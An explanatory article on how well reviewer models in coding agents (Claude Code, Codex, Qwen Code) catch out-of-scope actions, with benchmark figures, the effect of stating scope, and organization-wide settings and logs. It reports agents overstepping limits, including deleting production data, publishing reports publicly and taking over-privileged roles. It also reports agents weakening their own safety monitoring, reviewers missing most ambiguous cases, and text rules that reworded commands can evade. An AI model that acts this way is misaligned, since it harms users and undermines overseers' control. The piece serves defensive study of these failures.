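The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They knew they were in a study, the code was not theirs, and a mistake would not affect them. A developer looking at a command for a live payment database has much more reason to read it. The decline over a session is more likely to carry over to real work, because it matches what developers report about themselves.

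Willison accepts that a reviewer is better than constant prompts but notes that it missed 11% of the commands. He would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doubts that any reviewer could catch a plausible setup instruction that installs a malicious package. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

#### The comparison of flagged sessions

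For the other comparison, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

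These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often a typical session causes serious harm. The two groups may also have involved different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to approving each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval would contain more opportunities for serious harm, and the comparison would make auto mode look safer than it is.

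The reviewer has nevertheless stopped some serious mistakes. At Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent that tried to publish a report on a public site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. It also blocked an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the cloud account. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one refusal, though nobody has published how many were correct.

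A reviewer model is clearly an improvement for a company whose developers already bypass the checks, but Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a developer who reads every command carefully.

### Independent tests

In an independent study, Ji and colleagues found much higher error rates on requests that leave the permitted targets unclear. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 such tasks, covering cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting old files and removing branches. The request to clear out old previews resembles these tasks.

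Auto mode let through 81% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because file edits skipped the reviewer. But the reviewer also approved 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it examined. It blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated these tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent:

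| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The table is a poor basis for ranking the reviewers, because each judged its own agent's actions and the samples are small. Their decisions also vary from run to run. When the researchers had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

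#### Why the reviewers missed so much

Using a stronger reviewer model did not reliably reduce misses. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so it also blocked many more harmless actions. Giving reviewers more information about the targets did not reduce misses overall either.

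The main cause was missing instructions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the reviewer could not have known that.

Such cases count as reviewer errors because Anthropic designed its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the reviewer should have blocked the deletion of another person's files even without a specific rule.

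Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could affect. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses with scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
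| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents improved as well. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action.

This is close to the best possible case, because the added sentences contained the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. A real developer may forget a restriction or not know about it. Still, the finding suggests that stating known restrictions in the request is an easy precaution. For example, asking the agent to delete "only previews that the dashboard team owns" would help both the agent and the reviewer.

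The study also suggests that hiding tool results can increase misses. In a separate test with nine models, stating the scope reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results reduced it to 2%. A reviewer that knows the rule can use the results to check who owns a preview. Anthropic's concern about prompt injection still applies, so a harness might do better to look up the owner itself and give the reviewer only that fact.

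The reported miss rates differ mainly because the tests posed different problems:

| Test | Actions judged | Missed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester study | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's internal cases, March 2026 | Real overeager actions | 17% |
| OpenAI's evaluation of Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests, including unreviewed edits | 81% |
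| Yang and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | 54–93% |

So a reviewer model is fairly good at recognizing commands that look dangerous, but poor at working out limits that nobody has stated. Unless the company writes down which code is low-stakes, the reviewer model has to work that out too.

### Settings and logs for a whole organization

The central settings that keep a project from widening an agent's permissions can also govern approvals. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the limits it sets for its own use of Codex:

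- *Fixed settings.* Users can choose between a read-only sandbox and one that lets Codex edit the project. They cannot switch the sandbox off.
- *Network lists.* Codex can reach approved destinations and cannot reach forbidden ones, such as a public site for sharing text. Unfamiliar destinations need approval.
- *Command rules.* Codex can run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without asking, for example to view a pull request. Other rules block specific dangerous commands or require approval.
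- *Logins.* Codex works only with an account in OpenAI's own workspace, and stores its credentials in the operating system's protected store.
- *Logs.* The records cover users' requests, approval decisions, tool results, the use of MCP servers, and network connections that Codex allowed or refused.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that administrators can fix the choice of reviewer and its policy, and can limit developers to approved MCP servers. Codex checks a server's identity as well as its name, so a different server cannot pass as an approved one just by using its name.

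After a security alert, the logs show what the developer had asked for, which ordinary security software cannot show. A separate AI agent analyses the logs for OpenAI's security team, which decides whether the case was expected behaviour, an honest mistake or something worse. OpenAI also uses the logs to see where the sandbox interrupts people too often.

OpenAI's account describes these controls but does not measure how many incidents they prevent. Logs only record what happened, so they would help the company find out who deleted the payment team's previews but would not restore them. Logs also need protection from the agents. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI reported two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company should send its logs to a system that its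 agents have no permission to change.

In Claude Code, an organization can add its own instructions for the reviewer model. A developer's personal exceptions can override these instructions unless the organization marks them as unconditional. Administrators can also deny commands before the reviewer sees them and disable the mode that bypasses checks.

Even a rule that no developer can override matches the text of a command, so a deletion written differently could get past it. A storage token that covers only the dashboard team's previews would stop the deletion however it was written, even if the developer, the rules and the reviewer had all allowed it.
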